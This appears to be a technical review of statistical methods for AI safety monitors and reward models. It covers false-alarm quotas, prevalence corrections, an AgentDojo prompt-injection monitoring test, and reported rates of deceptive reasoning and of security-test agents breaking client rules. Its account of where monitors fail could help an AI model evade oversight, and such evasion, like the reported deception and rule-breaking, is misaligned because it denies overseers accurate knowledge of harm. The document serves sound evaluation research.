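Much of the shortfall behind the 64% detection rate came from a cautious cut-off rather than a poor ranking. The monitor produced only 0.7% false alarms when it was allowed 5%. Under the 10% quota, its looser cut-off caught 74% with 2.3% false alarms, so a cut-off that really produced 5% false alarms would have caught at least 74% of the same test cases. On the refusal task, the ranking was the main limit, since detection reached only 78% even with 9.1% false alarms. Some of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that did not, detection under the 5% quota was much the same, at 71%.

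A developer who knows the false-alarm quota in advance can train for it. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal monitor to rank cases well only where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate under the 10% quota rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence for the method, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% quota lowered detection from 72% to 57%. It does show that the monitor with the highest AUROC can be the worse choice under a fixed quota.

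### How many harmless cases a quota needs

The cautious cut-offs in Gao's tests came from small samples. An operator who wants at most 5% false alarms needs a cut-off at or above the score that 5% of all harmless cases exceed, but they see only a sample of those cases. The safest cut-off that the sample can supply is its highest score. This is still too low if every case in the sample happens to come from the lower 95%, which for n independent cases has a probability of

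0.95 × 0.95 × … = 0.95ⁿ

To be 95% confident in the cut-off, the operator needs this probability to be 5% or less. That takes at least 59 cases, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. Stricter quotas need many more cases.

| Quota | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the smallest samples that can justify any cut-off, and they don't guarantee any level of detection. In a test with agents that used a web browser, Gao's monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases. No cut-off met the standard for either quota, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and its false-alarm rate was zero for that reason alone.

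A sample just above the minimum gives a usable but strict cut-off. Gao had 69 harmless cases for the high-stakes task, so only the highest score could serve as the cut-off under the 5% quota. On average, one in 70 new harmless cases (1.4%) exceeds the highest of 69, far below the quota. For the refusal task, Gao had 372 harmless cases and could use the twelfth-highest score, which 3.2% of new harmless cases exceed on average. More harmless data therefore lets an operator use more of the quota and catch more harm with the same monitor.

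Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a less demanding method called *conformal risk control*. From n harmless cases, it takes the loosest cut-off for which

(false alarms among the n cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ quota

The extra 1 is there because the method cautiously counts the next, unseen case as a false alarm. For a 5% quota, 19 cases are enough, because 1 ÷ (19 + 1) is 5%. With 59 cases, this method allows two false alarms in the sample, whereas Gao's method allows none.

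Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee because it keeps the false-alarm rate within the quota only on average across the samples an operator might have drawn, and the operator has just one. With 19 cases, 38% of samples would give a cut-off whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also tested a version that stays within the quota with high confidence. It sets stricter cut-offs and usually needs more cases, so they suggest it for settings where exceeding the quota would have serious consequences.

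Both versions kept false alarms within the quota in tests on harmful conversations, even when the classifier was Llama Guard, which had the worst average calibration on prompts among the guards that Liu and colleagues examined. One would expect this, because the rule uses only the order of the scores.

A statistical guarantee on false alarms cannot make up for a poor ranking, so detection rates still varied. Detection was close to 100% on a data set for which the classifier had been specially trained, but it stayed below 80% for Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. In a test on mathematics problems, the researchers compared a model trained to check each step with a signal that takes less computation, the writing model's confidence in its own words. With a false-alarm quota of about 30%, the checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions,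 and the confidence signal caught about half.

All these methods also assume that the harmless cases in the sample are like those the monitor will score later. If an operator sets the cut-off on customer-service chats and then uses the monitor on programming sessions, false alarms may exceed the quota no matter how large the sample was.

### Alarms over repeated attempts

An agent may try a task several times, and a monitor may check each attempt. If each check of a harmless attempt has a false-alarm rate p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

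1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep the rate at 5% over ten attempts, the operator would need about 0.5% per attempt. Attempts at the same task are usually alike, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the true figure is often lower. Gao notes that without any assumption about independence, it can be anywhere from p to n × p (or 100%, if smaller).

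At a refusal rate of 0.05% per query, as in Anthropic's final system, a user who sends 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were independent. In reality, a few users probably get many refusals and most get none.

Long inputs can have a similar effect within a single check. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested score every position in a prompt and keep the highest values. One of them had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on short prompts and 82% on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (pieces of words). This is probably partly because more positions create more chances for a high score, although other probes of this kind did far better.

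One remedy is to count false alarms in the unit that matters to the operator. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor checks an answer repeatedly as the model writes it. They set the cut-off by the share of complete harmless answers that trigger an alarm at any point, so the quota accounts for the repeated checks.

Gao applied the same idea to whole tasks in an experiment with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents read text containing an attacker's instructions. A small Qwen model made ten attempts at each of 119 test cases. Monitors scored each attempt right after the agent read the planted instructions, before its next step, to predict whether it would carry them out. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe one. Of the cases that reached the scoring point, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe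 attempt, and many had both.

The probe that ranked single attempts best had an AUROC of 0.922, but it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt under a 5% false-alarm quota and only four under a 10% quota. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the quota applied to the highest score among all the safe attempts at a task. That maximum is higher than a typical attempt's score, so the cut-off was higher too.

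Three other monitors failed in the opposite direction, raising false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases (18.7% to 20.0%) under the 10% quota. The main probe raised 14. Gao calculates that this many would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time if the test cases were like the 100 cases used to set the cut-off. The two sets contained different tasks, and harmless attempts at the new tasks apparently got higher scores. A quota can work when scores aren't correct probabilities, but only if harmless cases keep getting the same scores.

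Gao had decided beforehand that the experiment needed at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, but it had 38, so Gao labels the support for the result insufficient. The shortfall does little to weaken the finding of zero detections, since 0 out of 38 is hard to reconcile with a true detection rate above about 9%. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only one kind of attack, one small agent and four groups of tasks. Every detection under the 5% quota came from the group that involved the messaging service Slack. The text-only monitor had a false-alarm rate of 14% on the Slack cases, compared with under 3% overall.

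Ten attempts per task is also a deliberately hard test. Gao recalculated the results for fewer attempts, setting new cut-offs each time. Under the 5% quota, the text-only monitor detected 36% of the unsafe cases with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The one-attempt figure rests on only 14 unsafe cases, but a decline with more attempts is expected. The ten-attempt results are therefore a poor guide for an operator whose agents run each task once, and vice versa.

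### Merged queues

The level of the risk scores matters again when one queue contains cases from two monitors. Suppose the operator launches a second product with its own calibrated monitor. That monitor gives 100 sessions a risk of 0.30, so 30 of them are harmful. One team reviews both products and has time for 200 sessions in total.

| Order of the queue | Sessions reviewed | Harmful sessions found |
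|---|---|---|
| By stated risk | 100 from C, 100 from B | 55 + 4 = 59 |
| By true risk | 100 from C, 100 from the second product | 55 + 30 = 85 |

Each monitor ranks its own sessions correctly, but the merged queue is in the wrong order because group B's stated risk of 0.40 is above 0.30. The reviewers would have to read all 1,000 sessions in groups B and C before reaching any from the second product. This also gives product teams an incentive to have their monitors overstate risk, since doing so gets them more of the reviewers' time.

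Separate queues with 100 reviews each would find all 85 in this example, but only because the split happens to be right. If the team could read just 100 sessions, it should read only group C, which would find 55, rather than 50 from each product, which would find about 43. To choose the split, the operator needs to know how the risks in the two queues compare, and the uncalibrated monitor doesn't provide that information.

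Turning each score into a percentile within its own product doesn't show the level of risk, because the top 1% of sessions in a safe product would look as urgent as the top 1% in a dangerous one.

A merged queue does not require full calibration, however. If both monitors overstated every risk by the same factor, the order would still be right. The three-group monitor fails because it overstates risk tenfold in group B, while the second monitor does not overstate it.

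Adding scores together raises a similar problem. In Anthropic's final system, a probe scores every exchange, and a larger classifier also scores the suspicious ones. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, with both expressed as the logarithm of the odds of harm. If an update made all of the probe's scores ten times larger, the probe would still rank exchanges the same way, but it would dominate the sum and could change the combined ranking. So even when each score ranks exchanges well, their sum may not if the scales differ from those the developers chose the weights for.

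### Ranking by probability times severity

Reviewers may also want to consider how damaging a case could be, not just how likely it is to be harmful. The natural way to do this is to sort cases by the probability of harm multiplied by its severity (the size of the loss if the case is harmful). If the monitor misstates the probabilities, this can reverse the true priorities, even among cases from a single monitor.

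Suppose the sessions in group B can access a production database, so harm there is five times as severe as in group C.

| Group | Severity | Stated risk × severity | True risk × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 0.40 × 5 = 2.00 | 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 |

Multiplying stated risk by severity puts group B first. A hundred reviews in group B would find four harmful sessions with a total severity of 20, while a hundred in group C would find 55 with a total severity of 55. The monitor ranked the groups correctly by risk, but it misstated the levels of risk, so multiplying by severity put the groups in the wrong order.

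The reversal happens whenever harm in group B is between about 2.4 and 13.75 times as severe as in group C. Both calculations put group C first below that range and group B first above it. As with merged queues, an error that multiplied every risk by the same factor would not change the order of the products of risk and severity.

Severity scores also need to be proportional to harm if they are multiplied by probabilities. A grade from 0 to 10, like the one Anthropic's model gave to flagged sessions, can sort sessions by severity. But multiplying a probability by that grade treats a 10 as only about 1.4 times as bad as a 7, even if the harm behind the 10 is a thousand times greater.

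## Estimating totals and setting budgets

The operator's manager wants to know how many harmful sessions to expect next month. A ranking can't provide that number because it contains no quantities. Managers also need the level of risk to decide how many people to hire, or to show that harm stays below a promised limit. Developers estimate such figures too. For example, OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5* estimates how often disallowed content would occur in traffic like that of the company's real users.

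### Adding up stated risks

If a monitor is calibrated, the sum of its stated risks is the expected number of harmful sessions. For the three-group monitor, the sum is

9,000 × 0.05 + 900 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.95 = 905

Only 100 sessions are harmful. Group A accounts for 441 of the 805 surplus sessions, because its error of about 0.05 applies to 9,000 sessions.

Suppose cleaning up after a harmful session takes four hours. A manager who trusted the sum would budget for 3,620 hours a month, or about 23 full-time staff, when 400 hours, or fewer than three staff, would be enough. The monitor that gives every session a risk of 0.01 predicts exactly 100 harmful sessions, which gives the right budget, but staff can't use it to choose which sessions to look at.

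A correct total requires only that the average stated risk is right, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, Jev's probabilities would have given a good estimate of the total across all its benchmarks but a poor one for a typical single benchmark.

Deciding how many reviews to fund takes more than a correct total. A correct ranking is enough to choose which sessions to review once the number is fixed, but whoever sets the number has to know how many harmful sessions further reviews would find. Based on the stated risks, the first 100 reviews would find 95 harmful sessions and each hundred after that would find 40. The actual numbers are 55 for the first hundred and 4 for each hundred after that. A manager who pays for reviews as long as each hundred finds at least ten harmful sessions would fund 1,000 reviews based on the stated risks and 100 based on the true ones.

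Even a calibrated total is only an expected value. If sessions are independent, the actual number of harmful ones varies around 100 with a standard deviation of about 8 for the recalibrated three-group monitor and 10 for the constant one, so a good ranking makes the total only slightly more certain. One attacker running dozens of sessions would increase both standard deviations. The total also understates changes in the base rate. If the number of harmful sessions doubled to 200, with the same shares falling in each group, the recalibrated monitor's risks would add up to only 131, because they were correct for the old base rate.

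### Counting flags

Many operators count flags instead of adding up risks. If the operator flags only group C, the monitor raises 100 flags. This equals the number of harmful sessions, but only because the 45 harmless sessions it flags happen to offset the 45 harmful sessions it misses in groups A and B.

The match disappears when the base rate changes, even if the monitor still catches 55% of harmful sessions and flags 0.45% of harmless ones.

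| Base rate | Harmful sessions | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 51 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 3% | 300 | 209 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 591 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches five or six harmful sessions and raises about 45 false alarms. An operator who used the number of flags to measure harm would report that it had fallen by half, when it had actually fallen by 90%.

False alarms and misses cancel at only one base rate. Write d for the detection rate and q for the false-alarm rate. The two errors are equal when q × (1 − b) = (1 − d) × b, which gives

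b = q ÷ (1 − d + q)

The flags overstate harm below this base rate and understate it above. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a real example, in which an AI judge decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a detection rate of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so by the formula its errors cancel at a base rate of about 20%. Correcting for these errors changed an estimate near 20% by less than one percentage point, but changed estimates of 5% to 8% by more. A raw figure of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 2%.

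### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the operator knows d and q, they can work back from the flags to the harm. The share of all sessions that the monitor flags, s, has two parts:

s = d × b + q × (1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives

b = (s − q) ÷ (d − q)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, s is 0.509%, q is 0.4545% and d is 55%. The numerator is 0.0545% and the denominator is 54.55%, so b is 0.1%, or 10 harmful sessions in 10,000. The formula does not use the stated risks or the old base rate.

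However, the correction recovers the 10 harmful sessions only on average. The number of false alarms varies by chance, and the correction magnifies that variation. Even with both rates known exactly, the estimate for a single batch of 10,000 sessions has a standard deviation of about 13. Fewer than 45 flags gives a negative estimate, which in practice means reporting zero. An error in the false-alarm rate also makes the estimate unreliable. If the operator believed the rate was 0.50%, the estimate would be about 2 harmful sessions, and at 0.40% it would be 20.

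The correction can also change how large an improvement looks. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. The monitor behind these figures caught 84% of deceptive responses, and 81% of its flags were correct. If both rates held for o3, the false flags and misses nearly cancelled out, and the true rate was about 4.6%. The monitor would also have wrongly flagged nearly 1% of o3's non-deceptive responses. If it wrongly flagged the same share for GPT-5-thinking, the true rate there was about 1.4%, and deception fell by 70% rather than the 56% in the raw figures.

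*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to AI agents that carry out security tests. Each of the 30 tasks had a goal the agent could reach only by breaking the client's rules. A script proved some violations, and an AI judge read the remaining runs. An expert then checked 100 of the runs the judge had read. The judge had flagged 50 of these, 36 of them correctly, and had missed no violations. With the sample reweighted to match all the runs, the judge's estimated detection rate was 100% and its false-alarm rate was 9.5%.

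| Agent | Violations, uncorrected | Violations, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.0% | 22.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 13.3% | 4.4% |

All eight agents kept their places in the ranking, but the level for Trinity fell by two thirds. The judge had flagged 9.3% of the Trinity runs it read, slightly less than its false-alarm rate, so the correction treated all 16 flags as false. But 72% of the flags in the expert's sample were right, and at that rate 11 or 12 of the 16 would be real violations. The correction assumes that the judge's false-alarm rate is the same for every agent, while the second estimate assumes that the same share of its flags is right for every agent. An audit that pools the agents can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

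### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by d − q, known as Youden's J. If a judge flags harmful and harmless cases at almost the same rate, J is close to zero, and dividing by it turns small errors into large ones. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the same formula to estimate how often 17 language models agree with authoritarian statements in open-ended answers. The estimate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 100%, and the intervals for two other models also reached 100%.

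Borrowed error rates can make an estimate less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. These judges detected correct answers instead of harmful sessions, but the formula is the same. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so no single pair of rates could fit both. Measuring the rates separately for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

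Sharing rates between models saves labels, and Fiedler recommends first checking that J is similar for each model. This check can reveal a problem, but passing it does not show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the data were consistent with no difference in J and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead.

In the extreme case, the monitor flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When s is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the error rates are, so the correction could not produce a usable estimate for this batch.

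The cause was mostly how the developers had connected the system. Its AI judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125. In 114 of these, it described problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart, and it scored all but one of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

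Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero from such a gate can't put any limit on the true rate. This is right for their gate, whose detection rate may well have been zero for these defects. But a zero does limit the true rate when a monitor's detection rate is known and above zero. For example, if a monitor catches 20% of defective conversations and flags none in a sample of 100, the true defect rate is probably below 15%.

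### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the count is to have people label a random sample of the traffic and measure directly how far the flags overstate harm. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*:

estimate = share flagged in all traffic − (share flagged in the sample − share harmful in the sample)

Suppose people label 2,000 sessions from the month in which 0.1% are harmful. On average, the sample contains 10.2 flags and 2 harmful sessions, so the flag rate is 0.41 percentage points higher than the harmful share. Subtracting this difference from the month's flag rate of 0.51% leaves 0.10%, or 10 sessions in 10,000. The operator does not need to estimate the detection rate, which can't be done reliably from two harmful sessions.

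The estimate is still noisy, with a standard deviation of about 17 sessions. Using only the human labels would reduce that to about 7, because nine flags in ten are false alarms and mostly add noise. A refinement called PPI++ weights the flags to minimize the variance. Here the weight would be about a tenth, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that the variance of PPI++ is lower still. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The researchers also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using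 AI judges, with human votes on a tenth of the comparisons. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide and so covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

The proof assumes that the labeled sample comes from the population the operator wants to measure. Suppose the labels date from last month, when 1% of sessions were harmful. At that base rate, flags and harmful sessions were equally common, so the measured overstatement is zero. Applied to this month's 51 flags, prediction-powered inference gives 51 harmful sessions. PPI++ gives at least 73, since it gives the old labels more weight. Rogan-Gladen gives 10, because the detection and false-alarm rates did not change. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the base rate to future work.

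PPI++ is the better choice when each population has fresh labels. With old labels, Rogan-Gladen can be better, provided the error rates have stayed the same. Neither method can make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

### Testing a promised limit

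Suppose the operator has promised that no more than 0.5% of sessions are harmful. In the month with 51 flags, the raw count suggests 0.51%, a breach, although the true rate is 0.1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a test for this situation. It converts the promised limit into the share of flags that the monitor would raise at exactly that limit, and then subtracts a margin for chance:

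highest passing share of flags = q + (d − q) × limit − margin

Without a margin, the limit of 0.5% corresponds to 73 flags in 10,000 sessions. The margin covers chance variation in the number of flags and the uncertainty in d and q, which are estimated from a labeled sample. It is 1.64 standard errors if the operator accepts a 5% chance of passing a system that is exactly at the limit.

If people labeled 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless sessions to measure the two rates, the operator could pass with up to 54 flags, so 51 flags would pass. With only 1,000 labeled harmless sessions and similar measured rates, the limit would be about 35. Even a system with no harmful sessions would usually exceed that limit, since the monitor would raise about 45 false alarms. To confirm the promise with this test, the operator would need more labeled harmless sessions or a monitor with fewer false alarms.

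Feng and colleagues warn that their approximation can become inaccurate when failures are rare or the labeled sample is very small, so the figures for this example are rough. One of their main simulations used a far easier limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from an AI judge. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually identified safe systems more often than their own test did. They defend their method because it shows the judge's error rates, which helps an evaluator choose a judge. All the practical methods performed much worse than a test given the exact error rates.

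### Sampling guided by a risk score

When harm is rare, a random sample wastes most of the labels on harmless cases. A risk score can direct the labeling to more useful cases, even if it isn't calibrated. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy.

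Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection grows with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected. A language model labels the selected items, and the system divides each item's contribution by its known chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 20 chance represents 20 similar items.

The three-group monitor shows why the score can be wrong. Suppose the operator samples each session with a probability equal to its *stated* risk and has people label the sampled sessions.

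| Group | Chance of selection | Sessions labeled | Harmful sessions found | Found ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 450 | 0.45 | 9 |
| B | 0.40 | 360 | 14.4 | 36 |
| C | 0.95 | 95 | 52.25 | 55 |
| All | | 905 | 67.1 | 100 |

On average the estimate is exactly 100, although the same stated risks add up to 905. The division works whatever the true risks are, because the operator chose the selection probabilities and knows them. A simple random sample of 905 sessions would contain only nine harmful ones, and its estimate would have a standard deviation of 32 instead of 15. The miscalibration helps in this case, because selecting in proportion to the *true* risks would leave so few group A sessions in the sample that the standard deviation would rise to about 23.

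A worse score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues degraded the risk score until it separated violating from harmless content much less well. The average error stayed below 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the highest scores, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then represented very large numbers of others. On Pinterest's real traffic, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

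Dividing by the selection probability corrects for how the system chose the items, but not for labeling mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the labeler catches 90% of it but wrongly labels 0.1% of everything else as violating, the estimate is about 90% too high. Roughly half of the apparent violations are false. Missed violations matter much less. Even a labeler that caught only half of them would lower the estimate by at most half, whereas the relative error from false positives keeps growing as violations become rarer.

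The rates AI companies publish are often this low. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A method that wrongly counted one in 2,000 of the remaining users would add about 400,000 to either figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly.

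Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling prompts mainly to avoid false positives. People also check a subsample of the labels, selected with the same known probabilities, so that the measured error rates apply to views and not just to items. Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many confirmed harmless cases, so most of the content they check breaks no rule. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeler's bias becomes large enough to look like a real trend.

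## Reward models: ranking answers and judging whether one is good enough

A safety classifier can be badly wrong about the level of risk, but its training labels do record whether each case was harmful. Most reward models learn from labels that record only which of two answers a person preferred. A pair of terrible answers can therefore get the same label as a pair of excellent ones. A reward model can learn from these labels how to rank answers, but not whether an answer is good enough to use.

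### What comparisons leave open

A labeler usually sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability of that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with equal reward, a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1, and an 88% chance if it is higher by 2. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive this formula by assuming that every answer has one true value, that each labeler adds a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution.

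Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

This is the logarithmic score that forecasters use, applied to preferences. The loss is 0.13 if the model gave the chosen answer an 88% chance, and 2.13 if it gave that answer a 12% chance.

Now add a constant c to the reward of every answer to one prompt. The difference between two answers becomes

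(reward of A + c) − (reward of B + c) = reward of A − reward of B

The constant c cancels, so the preference probabilities and losses for that prompt stay the same. Each prompt can have its own constant. More comparisons of the same kind would not help determine c, since none of them depends on it.

Suppose an answer with a quality of 0 is just good enough. Suppose also that a reward model correctly scores the differences between answers to the same prompt, but adds 4 to the score of every answer to a hard prompt and subtracts 1 from the score of every answer to an easy one.

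| Prompt | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, answer 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Hard, answer 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Hard, answer 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Easy, answer 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Easy, answer 2 | 1 | 0 |

The best of the three bad answers gets a reward of 3, while the better of the two good answers gets 1. A developer who keeps every answer with a reward of at least 2 would keep two bad answers and throw away both good ones. Yet the training loss on these prompts is as low as it would be if the rewards equaled the answers' true qualities.

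In practice, a reward model uses one neural network to score answers to every prompt, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants. The network's earlier training may also give the level of its scores some meaning. But if the constants are wrong, the loss doesn't correct them.

Some developers train several reward models and treat disagreement between their rewards as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes how this can make uncertainty look high when two models' rewards differ only by a large constant, even though the models agree on every comparison. A common remedy is to add a penalty that pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero. The choice of constant is still arbitrary, because a pair of terrible answers and a pair of excellent ones would then both average about zero.

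### Three properties and four uses

A reward model can have any of three useful properties:

- **Order within a prompt:** better answers to the same prompt get higher rewards.
- **Calibrated preferences:** when the reward difference implies a 73% preference, people choose that answer about 73% of the time.
- **Comparable level:** the same reward means the same quality whatever the prompt.

The model in the example ranks answers correctly and has calibrated preferences, but its reward levels are not comparable across prompts. If it also tripled every reward, the ranking would stay correct but the preferences would no longer be calibrated, because a true 73% preference would become 95%.

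| Use | Order within a prompt | Calibrated preferences | Comparable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of N answers | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Filtering many prompts with one cut-off | Needed if a prompt has several answers | Not needed | Needed |
| Refusing when no answer is acceptable | Needed | Not needed | Needed, with a known acceptable score |
| Reinforcement learning | Needed | Not strictly, but the size of differences matters | Not needed |

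In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer uses the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Filtering answers by a fixed cut-off also requires rewards to be comparable across prompts. Refusing when no answer is good enough requires, in addition, knowing the reward at which an answer becomes acceptable.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its expected reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Adding the same constant to the reward for every answer to a prompt doesn't change which behavior is best, because the expected reward shifts by the same amount whatever the model writes. Tripling all the rewards does matter, because the penalty then counts for a third as much relative to the reward.

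### Accuracy and calibrated preferences

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher reward. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examines whether accurate reward models also have calibrated preferences. The researchers used the benchmark RewardBench 2, in which a reward model scores four answers to a prompt and should give the best one the highest score. They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to convert the four rewards into each answer's probability of being the best, and then measured the expected calibration error (ECE).

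Better-calibrated models tended to have higher benchmark scores. The correlation was strong but imperfect, so a developer can't substitute one measure for the other. It was strongest for safety and for recognizing answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two areas a small error can make the whole answer wrong, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

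Some of the correlation may be automatic. If a model always assigns its top-ranked answer a probability near 100%, its calibration error rises and falls with its error rate. A more accurate model would then look better calibrated despite being just as overconfident.

These tests also don't check the level of the rewards, because adding a constant to all four rewards leaves the four probabilities unchanged. The same is true of the calibration results in *RewardUQ*, which compares several kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty. The models' preference probabilities had an ECE below 0.1, although the smaller models were slightly overconfident when they predicted a strong preference. A developer could read both sets of results as encouraging about calibration, but neither is evidence that one cut-off would work across prompts.

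### Why a perfect ranking can slow training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always the best choice for best-of-N selection but can be a very poor choice for reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning methods they study make answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. If the answers that a language model is likely to write all get nearly the same reward, each step changes very little. Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the reward over the language model's own answers to a prompt. They prove a minimum training time for any given improvement, and this minimum is proportional to

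1 ÷ (average reward variance)^(1/3)

When the variance in reward is a thousandth as large, the minimum time needed to improve either reward or true quality is ten times as long. This can happen even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, because it can still give the likely answers almost the same reward.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. For the "true" reward, they used a strong public reward model in place of human judgment. They also trained five imperfect reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The table shows the two extremes of the five, along with the squeezed and true rewards.

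| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on answers from an existing data set | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

(They first put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the variance by 100 without separating the answers any better.)

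True quality rose much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, the rise in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation comes largely from the squeezed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Six models are also too few for precise correlations.

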